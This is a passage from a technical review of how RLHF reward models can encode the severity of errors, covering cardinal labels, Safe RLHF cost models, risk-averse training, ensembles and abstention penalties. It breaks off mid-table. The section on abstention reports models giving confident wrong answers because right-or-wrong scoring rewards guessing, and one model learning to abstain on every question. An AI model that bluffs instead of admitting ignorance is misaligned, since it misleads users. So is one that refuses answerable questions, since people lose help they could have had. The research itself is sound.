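| Ignores it | +2.2 |
| Weights every triage record by 20 | +2.2 |
| Adds a margin of 20 to emergency records | +2.1 |
| Weights emergency records by 20 | −0.8 |
| Fits stated differences of 1 and 20 | −1.1 |

Regression needs a scale with no minimum score, though. On a 0-to-4 helpfulness scale like the one Wang and colleagues used, a useless answer and a lethal one can both get a 0.

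### What people would pay for a better reply

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as the scale because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar on every prompt, whereas points on a rating scale don't guarantee such a ratio. They prove that with accurate dollar amounts for every pair of replies, regression finds the feasible assistant the developer most prefers, which their impossibility theorem rules out for ordinal feedback. For the proof, they assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

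They then collected more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from a public dataset by Anthropic. Labellers put the better reply on top and entered the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the other. For part of the data, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better reply. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse reply to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In another, with a low value (0.13), both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly.

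Whitfill and Slocum's *cardinal DPO* computes scores from the assistant as DPO does, then fits the differences between scores to the stated amounts. When predicting amounts for new pairs, a model trained this way had a squared error 56% smaller than a DPO model trained only on which response was preferred. This is partly to be expected, since only the cardinal model was trained on amounts, but it does mean the amounts weren't pure noise.

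The clearest result comes from a small experiment with human judgments. Each trial involved two assistants that differed on only three prompts. A labeller compared and priced the replies to each prompt, and both training methods used this feedback to favour one of the assistants. The labeller then chose between the two assistants as a whole. Cardinal DPO favoured the labeller's choice, or one the labeller liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, and in those cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The prices therefore helped predict how people trade one prompt off against another, which is the information that is missing according to the theorem. Since the same people supplied the prices and the final choice, the experiment tests whether labellers are consistent, not whether their prices match the harm an error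 would do.

In a second experiment, a reward model stood in for the human labellers and supplied exact differences. A 7-billion-parameter assistant trained with cardinal DPO earned a 50% higher average reward than one trained with DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO assistant did after 14,000. Most of the advantage came from pairs with a large difference. These results are a best case, because the labels had no noise and the evaluator's values matched theirs exactly.

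With the real prices and full training, the gains were small:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
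| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum hoped, cardinal DPO loses some accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But random guessing would score 50% on the first five measures, and both methods score lower than that on differences of substance. The team gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for drift, $\beta$, and changing it could matter more than changing the labels. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred reply in 65% of all pairs and DPO in 50%, while at 0.25 both favoured it in only 34%.

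The prices may also be unreliable, partly because nobody actually paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly, but a labeller pricing advice about a stranger's illness has less to base a price on than a shopper does. Only five people took part, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and they agreed about 67% of the time on a separate set of shared examples.

 

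After the team divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, the distribution had a single peak and thinner tails than the Bradley–Terry model implies. If some errors in the data were hundreds of times worse than others, a few prices should have been hundreds of times larger. Either these everyday conversations contained few severe errors, or the labellers priced severe errors too close to milder ones.

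Labellers also can't report the size of an error they don't notice. But regression on the reported sizes has one advantage over counting votes: a few labellers who notice a danger can outweigh many who don't. Suppose 95 labellers out of 100 prefer a fluent but dangerous answer by 1, while five spot the danger and prefer the safe answer by 100. Training on order alone puts the dangerous answer 2.9 points ahead, but averaging the sizes puts the safe answer ahead by about 4. Averaging also gives a careless or exaggerating labeller a great deal of power. And each pair in the training data had only one labeller, so an expert's judgement could correct the others only if the network generalised from similar pairs.

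### Strength from indirect signals

Developers can also look for the strength of a preference without asking judges for a number. They can, for instance, have judges compare errors across prompts, such as a wrong dose in one conversation and a clumsy letter in another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that comparisons across prompts trained better reward models than comparisons within them, though it used another reward model as the ground truth. These comparisons still give only a ranking, but they connect prompts that ordinary preference data leaves separate.

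Kaufmann and colleagues use signals that annotation produces anyway, such as how quickly a person chose or how many annotators agreed. A quick choice often means a strong preference, but some people are simply faster than others. Their method, ResponseRank, therefore sorts comparisons into groups within which the signal should be reliable, such as all the choices by one annotator. Inside each group it ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and ignores the raw times. It then trains the reward model to make that ranking probable. For two comparisons with score gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the first seems stronger, the probability is

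$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which must rank last. This keeps the gaps in favour of the replies that people chose. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

On simulated choices, ResponseRank matched ordinary training while using 61–83% as much data. The team then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of replies. Ranking the pairs by how much the annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in categories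 and reasons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) extends the idea to mouse and eye movements. In a small trial, human judges rated assistants trained with these signals significantly better than assistants trained with a scorer that used only text.

The signal that worked best, agreement, has the same limits for measuring error costs as the vote shares behind ordinary scores. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences can determine scores up to their zero point and unit. If the ranking followed harm, that would be enough to recover how many times worse one error is than another, but agreement and speed mostly reflect how obvious the difference is.

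### A separate model of harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept harm apart from helpfulness. Annotators first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a *cost model*, which gives each reply a cost $C$. For a pair in which reply 1 is the more harmful, the loss is

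$$-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)-\log\sigma(s_1C_1)-\log\sigma(s_2C_2),$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms work like the safety labels in the robot experiments and set the border between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero.

Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average cost is below. After three rounds, human evaluators found a 7-billion-parameter assistant more helpful and less harmful than before.

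A limit on the average cost can miss a few severe errors. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the assistant passes. The cost model may also score the worst reply below 50, because the gaps between its scores come from the same Bradley–Terry formula that understated severe costs in the robot experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained assistant is to meet its limit.

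In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object to any use of rankings. They argue that comparisons can cause a safe reply to be scored as unsafe just because it is slightly less safe than another. In their example, a very safe reply has a cost of −0.9. Five replies produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and at that ratio the best-fitting cost of the less safe reply is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

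The example doesn't quite match Dai and colleagues' loss, in which every comparison adds a safety term for each of its replies, so the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The less safe reply's cost $C$ then settles where $\sigma(C)=\sigma(-0.9-C)$, which gives −0.45, clearly below zero. A flexible model trained on consistent labels would therefore not make this mistake.

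The evidence that the original cost model was too strict is more persuasive. That model classified only 94 of 1,000 replies by the Safe RLHF assistant as safe. Pandit and colleagues' replacement classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed that 714 of those were. The original model seemed to react to alarming words. For example, it classified a refusal to help with stealing data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the method "dangerous and unethical".

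The replacement learns from absolute labels, safe or unsafe, on 2,500 examples, without any comparisons. Pandit and colleagues also replaced the moving price with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. On prompts from their own collection, human reviewers judged the resulting assistants as follows:

| | Moving price | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost model with rankings** | 64.0% safe | 70.3% safe |
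| **Cost model with absolute labels** | 75.3% safe | 93.6% safe |

Absolute labels may well separate safe replies from unsafe ones more accurately, but they don't show how harmful an unsafe reply is. If every annotator calls a reply unsafe, the new model should score it close to 1 on its scale from 0 to 1, whether the reply would cause a rash or a death. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest severity scales as future work.

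### Who could supply the costs

Experts are the obvious people to rate the severity of errors that lay people overlook. A pharmacist can see that a dose is ten times too high and has some idea of what it would do to the patient. But that knowledge doesn't settle how many needless hospital visits are worth accepting to prevent one overdose. The answer depends partly on values and budgets, and hospitals and regulators already have to make this judgment.

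However, a reply that suits a creative-writing assistant may break the rules in financial services or put a patient at risk, as Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. Their reward model takes an organisation's written rules as input along with the conversation. To make it respond to strictness, they trained it on pairs of rules, one stricter than the other, with a margin in the loss. It reached an F1 score of 94.6% on one test of configurable safety and 75.8% on another. F1 weights missed violations and false alarms equally, so these results don't show how well the model works when one of these mistakes is far worse than the other.

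Users know their own circumstances best, such as whether they live ten minutes or three hours from a hospital. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) lets them adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. The team trains one copy of a model to be harmless and another to be harmful, subtracts the harmful copy's parameters from the harmless copy's, and adds the difference back at the strength the user chooses. It does the same for helpfulness. On one model, a GPT-4o judge rated the resulting assistant 5.0 for helpfulness and 7.4 for harmlessness, compared with 3.4 and 8.5 for Safe RLHF. But a single harmlessness control can't reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others, because turning it up affects medical and trivial risks together.

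When the people supplying costs disagree, training in effect averages their cost ratios. Suppose an insurer sets the ratio for a missed emergency at 12, a parent sets it at 50, and each weights half of the records. The reward model behaves as if the ratio were 31, which means sending patients to hospital above a 3.1% chance of an emergency. This policy sends a patient with a 4% chance to hospital, whom the insurer would have reassured, and reassures a patient with a 2.5% chance, whom the parent would have sent.

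Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in theory by treating the preferences as the developer's own. In practice they had several labellers, and they put the labellers' prices on a common scale by dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation. That is reasonable if everyone prices a similar mix of conversations. But if a doctor prices only drug doses and an editor prices only cover letters, this scaling makes a typical dosing error count about as much as a typical clumsy sentence.

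## Can risk-averse reinforcement learning replace missing costs?

Even if nobody specifies how harmful each mistake is, a developer can change how training uses the reward model's scores. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score, so many slightly better replies can make up for one terrible one. *Risk-averse* reinforcement learning gives more weight to the worst results, which might steer an assistant away from disastrous replies even when the reward model understates how bad they are.

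### Two alternatives to the average

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst given fraction of results. For a reward $R$ and a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R\le q_\alpha\big],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value with a share $\alpha$ of the results at or below it. If many results are tied at that value, only enough of them count to make up the fraction. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the single worst result.

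*Entropic risk* keeps all the results but weights the bad ones exponentially:

$$-\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-aR}\big].$$

This is Zellner's best estimate under LINEX loss, with the reward in place of the unknown quantity. A larger $a$ means more caution.

### A rare disaster

A *policy* is a rule for choosing replies. Suppose policy A scores +1 in 99% of cases and causes a disaster in the other 1%, while policy B always scores 0.4. The table shows how A's value depends on the reward model's score for the disaster.

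| Score of the disaster | A's mean | A's worst-5% average | A's entropic risk ($a=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| −10 | 0.89 | −1.2 | 0.80 |
| −50 | 0.49 | −9.2 | −8.7 |
| −100 | −0.01 | −19.2 | −54 |

If the disaster's true value is −100, B is the better policy, and the plain mean ranks it higher when the disaster is scored correctly. If the reward model scores the disaster at −50, the mean wrongly ranks A higher, but CVaR ranks B higher. At −10, CVaR still ranks B higher, but this version of entropic risk does not. At −1, all three measures rank A higher.

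Risk aversion can therefore compensate for a score that moderately understates how bad a mistake is. CVaR at 5% multiplies A's average shortfall from its usual reward of 1 by $1/0.05=20$. Choosing the fraction that corrects the score exactly requires knowing how far the score is from the true value. If the true value is −100, the right fraction is 2/101, or about 2%, for a score of −1, and 51/101, or about 50%, for a score of −50. A developer who knew the size of the error could correct the score directly instead.

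A stricter fraction also can't restore distinctions that are missing from the scores. Suppose policy C makes a harmless spelling mistake in 1% of cases, and the reward model scores both the spelling mistake and the disaster at −1. A and C then have identical distributions of scores, so every risk measure gives them the same value. CVaR ranks both above B at 5% and below B at 2%.

If the costs are already right, risk aversion counts them twice. When the disaster's true value is −50, A is the better policy on average, but CVaR still favours B. The effect can be large in triage. Suppose the training costs are correctly set at 20 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless hospital visit, and patients differ only in what turns out to be wrong with them. If a small share $p$ of them have emergencies, the average cost in the worst 5% of cases is $20p/0.05=400p$ for reassuring everyone and 1 for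 sending everyone to hospital. The cost threshold for sending everyone to hospital therefore falls from 4.8% to 0.25%, as if the cost ratio were about 400. People who satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms have no reason to want this extra caution, because the values they assign to outcomes already include their attitude to risk.

A developer could instead compare policies by a quantile, which requires only the order of the outcomes. Pairwise preferences can supply that order, at least for replies to the same prompt. A quantile can limit how often bad outcomes happen, but it doesn't measure how bad they are. Disasters make up only 1% of A's results, so A's 5th percentile is +1 even if the disaster kills a thousand people. A's 0.5th percentile is the disaster, so B ranks higher at that percentile even if the "disaster" is a spelling mistake, provided that it ranks below B's result.

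### Three sources of spread

A risk measure needs a set of results to take the worst fraction of, and methods for language models draw that set from different places:

- *The assistant's own sampling.* An assistant chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth.
- *The mix of prompts.* Some requests, such as questions about overdoses, lead to worse replies than others.
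- *Doubt about the reward model.* Several reward models may give the same reply different scores, and it may be unclear which to believe.

Guarding against one source gives little protection from the others. For example, if an assistant always gives the same dangerous answer to a rare question, its sampled output doesn't vary, so the worst tenth of its answers to that question is no worse than the average.

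Taking the worst fraction across prompts also requires comparing scores between prompts. Comparisons within prompts don't fix the zero point of each prompt's scores, so scores from a reward model trained only on them can't be used to identify which prompts belong in the worst 5%. Methods that take the worst replies to each prompt separately don't have this problem.

None of these sources includes what happens to the user after a reply. In the triage example, the reward model that learned from outcomes scores reassurance 2.2 points above hospital for every patient. The one patient in ten with an emergency doesn't appear as a low score, because each reply's score is an average over all patients. The lowest scores belong to the replies that recommend hospital, so raising the worst scores would push the assistant further towards reassurance.

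Some work applies risk measures to the assistant's drift from its starting model rather than to the harm from its mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, built CVaR and entropic risk into DPO and applied both to this drift, word by word. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, their better version had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO. Limiting drift is useful for keeping training stable, but a small drift can still change a safe dose to a fatal one.

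### Training on the lowest scores

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to imitate positive or non-toxic text. Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, the language model completed a batch of prompts, a fixed model scored the completions, and the algorithm updated the language model using only the lowest-scoring completions. Because each batch mixes prompts, this guards mainly against difficult prompts.

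Chaudhary and colleagues trained on the whole batch at first, then gradually dropped the best completions until only a chosen fraction remained, such as the worst 40% or 20%. Starting with only the worst completions would have given the model few good ones to learn from.

They tested the method on movie reviews that the model had to finish positively and on comments that it had to continue without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

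| Model and task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, movie reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains are consistent, but the GPT-J result comes from a single run and GPT-2's scores on the reviews varied considerably between runs. The model also became slightly worse at predicting sample text. On the reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Reducing the fraction from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

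Chaudhary and colleagues report that risk-averse training did better on average over all prompts, not just the difficult ones. This means ordinary RLHF had not found the policy with the highest average score. Either it had not finished learning, or the risk-averse model scored higher by moving further from its starting point, which would fit its higher perplexity. The gains may therefore come from more training on hard examples rather than from a different balance between average and worst results.

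### An adjustable level of caution

Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each level of caution. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes the fraction $\alpha$ as an input, so a hospital could choose 10% and a novelist 90%. The method guards against bad replies that the assistant might sample by chance, since it focuses on the worst fraction of replies to each prompt.

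It uses an equivalent formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the boundary of the tail. For policy A with a disaster at −50, this boundary is 1, and the formula gives $1-20\times0.01\times51=-9.2$, as before. A small network learns to predict the boundary for each prompt and fraction $\alpha$. It raises its prediction when less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled replies fall below the predicted boundary. Replies above the boundary all count the same, while a reply below it loses $1/\alpha$ points for every point of shortfall.

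In each training step, the algorithm picks prompts and values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, samples 32 replies to each prompt, and updates both the boundary and the assistant. The chosen $\alpha$ sets the mixture of five small adjustments to the network's attention layers, and the original parameters stay fixed.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews, toxic prompts and the harmlessness task from Safe RLHF. The table shows the harmlessness results for Pythia-70M, a tiny language model by current standards. The scores are the outputs of a learned cost model with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

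| Model | Worst 20% of replies | Worst 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Starting model, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model did about as well as models trained for one level of caution, even at levels it had not seen in training. The same was true for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Raising the caution setting $\alpha$ from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the score on the worst 20% of replies from 8.55 to 6.12.

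In theory, however, the setting should have no effect on a sufficiently flexible and fully trained model. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the score minus the penalty for drift, and ordinary RLHF maximises the average of the same quantity. The exact RLHF solution makes this quantity equal for every reply to a given prompt. In the triage example, training raises reassurance from 50% of replies to 90%, so the quantity is $2.2-\log(0.9/0.5)\approx1.6$ for reassurance and $0-\log(0.1/0.5)\approx1.6$ for hospital. The average over the worst 10% of replies therefore equals the overall mean. No other policy has a higher mean, and a worst-case average never exceeds the mean, so ordinary RLHF is also the best risk-averse solution at every $\alpha$.

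The differences in the table must then come from limits on the model or its training. The results support this explanation, since training on the worst 10% of replies beat training on the worst 90% even when the test covered the worst 80%. But on the movie reviews, where scores varied much more between runs, the model trained on the worst 10% did worse on the 80% test, scoring 0.79 against 0.89. Because the effect of the risk level depends on incomplete training, it is a poor substitute for a cost ratio.

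Rare errors are also hard to sample. A reply the assistant gives 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of appearing among 32 samples, and one it gives once in 10,000 times has a 0.3% chance. Some of these replies will turn up over a long training run, but the test drew only 64 replies per prompt and would usually miss them.

Liu and colleagues say they have no rule for choosing $\alpha$. They note that energy planners often try values from 0.1 to 0.01, and that other researchers have estimated people's own $\alpha$ from their choices. They recommend that developers of medical and legal assistants restrict users to a tested range, because users who can adjust $\alpha$ could make the assistant less cautious.

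### Putting the limit on harm

A developer can keep the drift penalty out of the tail by applying the risk measure to a separate cost, like the one whose average Safe RLHF limits. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, they require

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_{\text{trained}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

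The weights $w$ determine how much each part of the cost distribution counts. Equal weights count the whole distribution equally, weighting only the highest costs corresponds to CVaR, and putting all the weight on one point corresponds to a quantile. The costs are pooled across many prompts and replies, so their distribution reflects both the mix of prompts and the randomness in the assistant's sampling.

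The method is based on *first-order stochastic dominance*, which holds when the trained model's cost is at least as low as the comparison model's at every quantile. This is useful to a developer with unreliable costs because dominance depends only on the order of outcomes. If the costs of the worst mistakes are too close together, spreading them out without changing their order doesn't affect whether one model dominates. But often neither model does. A and B are an example, because A is better in most cases and worse in a few.

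The actual requirement is weaker than dominance because it adds up reductions in cost and ignores increases. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, a model could lower 99% of its costs by 11 points, raise the worst 1% by 2,000 and still pass, although its average cost would rise by about 9. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the limit controls the chosen risk measure only once such increases have disappeared, which they say typically happens near the end of training.

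Qwen2.5-3B was trained on comparisons of helpfulness and harmfulness. The cost model used in training also evaluated the results in the second column below. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

| Training | Replies judged safe | Less / more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55% | 12% / 68% |
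| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| Single quantile | 88% | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR | 97% | 29% / 25% |

The CVaR version had the largest share of safe replies and reduced the worst costs compared with Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its replies were less helpful according to the reward model. Its advantage on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between runs. The quantile version varied most, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in its share of safe replies. Two of the seven versions that Chittepu and colleagues tried did slightly worse than Safe RLHF even on the risk measure those versions targeted, though these differences were also within the variation between runs.

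None of these experiments used the costs of real harm. Chaudhary and colleagues scored sentiment and toxicity, Liu and colleagues added a learned cost model, and Chittepu and colleagues used a cost model trained on pairwise comparisons. Improving the lowest scores is a fair test of the algorithms, but it doesn't show whether they compensate for understated harm. Researchers could test this directly with the simulated robots, whose collision costs are known, by understating the largest costs by known factors, training with and without risk aversion, and measuring the true damage.

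### Doubt about the reward model

One way to guard against a reward model overrating some replies is to train several, called an *ensemble*, and distrust replies on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. A single model that badly overrates a reply can still raise the mean a lot, but the lowest score won't be too high as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the reply.

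Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of entropic risk. They replace each reply's score with

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible scores for that reply. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$.

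For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 2 points, and the other two detect a danger and give it −4. With $\beta=0.5$, the rules produce very different scores:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 |
| Entropic risk | −3.2 |
| Lowest score | −4 |
| Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ | −5.6 |

Here a minority of members that score a dangerous response low can outweigh the majority, which is the main way ensembles could help with severe errors. The variance rule overcorrects, giving a score lower than any member's. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores. Variance is also hard to estimate from few members, and with five members the typical relative error is about 71%. For heavy-tailed scores, they suggest CVaR. Their paper is only theoretical, so it doesn't establish which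 rule produces the safest assistant.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for doubt about the reward as for the drift penalty, so training is more pessimistic when it allows more drift. This is a sensible default against reward errors, but the strength of the drift penalty has no particular connection to the harm a wrong dose would do, and they note that the two settings need not match.

Ensembles also take a lot of memory (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). One alternative is a single reward model that outputs a range of scores. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained such a model by quantile regression and gave scores less influence when the range was wide. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives a good answer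 8 points and a long, repetitive one 20. The four answers in the group average 9, so ordinary training pushes the assistant away from the good answer and towards the bad one.

Pan and colleagues' weighting reduces the influence of uncertain scores, which is different from being pessimistic about them. If the reward model gives a strange reply a very low score but is unsure of it, the weighting would also weaken the push away from that reply. This helps keep noise out of training, but a developer worried about a fatal dose would want a stronger push away.

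All these methods work only if doubt about the reward shows up as disagreement or a wide range of scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in preference training. But the members still learn from the same comparisons. If the judges overlooked a dangerous dose, ten reward models may all score it close to a safe one, and even the lowest score will be too high.

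## What happens when training penalises wrong answers more than abstaining?

For some questions, a program can check the answer against a key, so no human judges are needed. Developers already train assistants this way on mathematics, code and factual questions, and call it *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. They can set the penalty for an error directly in the reward, without preference data. A right answer might earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −20.

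### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most such training, and most tests of assistants, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

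Developers also use these tests to compare models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the factual test SimpleQA. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

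Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. By Chow's rule, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A model that scores below zero would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that at least 33 of about three dozen leading models scored below zero in 2025. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on the test with 57%. But the website Live in the Future reports that when GPT-5.5 didn't know the answer, it gave a confident wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten. It therefore got roughly 38% of all questions wrong, for an average score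 of about 0.2. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would average below −2.5.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers helps only a little. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 11 leading models of the time an "I don't know" option and stated penalties of up to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model used the option, although they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate means an average score of about −5 points per question. On harder science questions, GPT-4o raised its abstention rate from 5% to 21%. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

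### Rewards of +1, 0 and −λ

The same marks can serve as a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) does this with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Suppose a model samples several replies to a question, and each is either wrong or an abstention. The ordinary reward gives them all 0, so training doesn't favour any of them, while the new reward favours the abstentions. When some replies are right, the new reward pushes the model away from abstaining. During training, abstention quickly dropped to nearly zero under the ordinary reward but stayed at a meaningful level under the new one.

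Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each value of the penalty $\lambda$ they tested. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on hard competition maths problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
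| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removes almost half of the wrong answers and loses less than one right answer in a hundred. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 wrong answers per hundred but loses 19 right ones. If an error really does 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the average score still rises, from 0.30 to 0.35. If it does 5 times as much, the score falls from 0.56 to 0.49.

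Penalties of 1 to 5 cut a smaller model's wrong answers on logic puzzles from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything.

### How group normalisation erases the penalty

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of replies. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the reply's *advantage*, sets how much training raises or lowers the probability of that reply. The division, called *group normalisation*, keeps these changes at a similar size for every question, but it can remove the penalty altogether.

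He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive this for a group with only two reward values, a higher one $r_H$ and a lower one $r_L$. If a share $s$ of the replies earns $r_H$, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\bar r = s\,r_H+(1-s)\,r_L, \qquad \text{sd}=(r_H-r_L)\sqrt{s(1-s)}.$$

The higher reward is $(1-s)(r_H-r_L)$ above the mean, and the lower one is $s(r_H-r_L)$ below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap between them:

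$$A_H=\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_L=-\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}.$$

The advantages depend only on how many replies earned each reward. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, penalties of 1 and 100 therefore teach exactly the same thing. With all three outcomes in the group, the penalty still has some effect, but a weak one:

| Group of eight replies | Penalty | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
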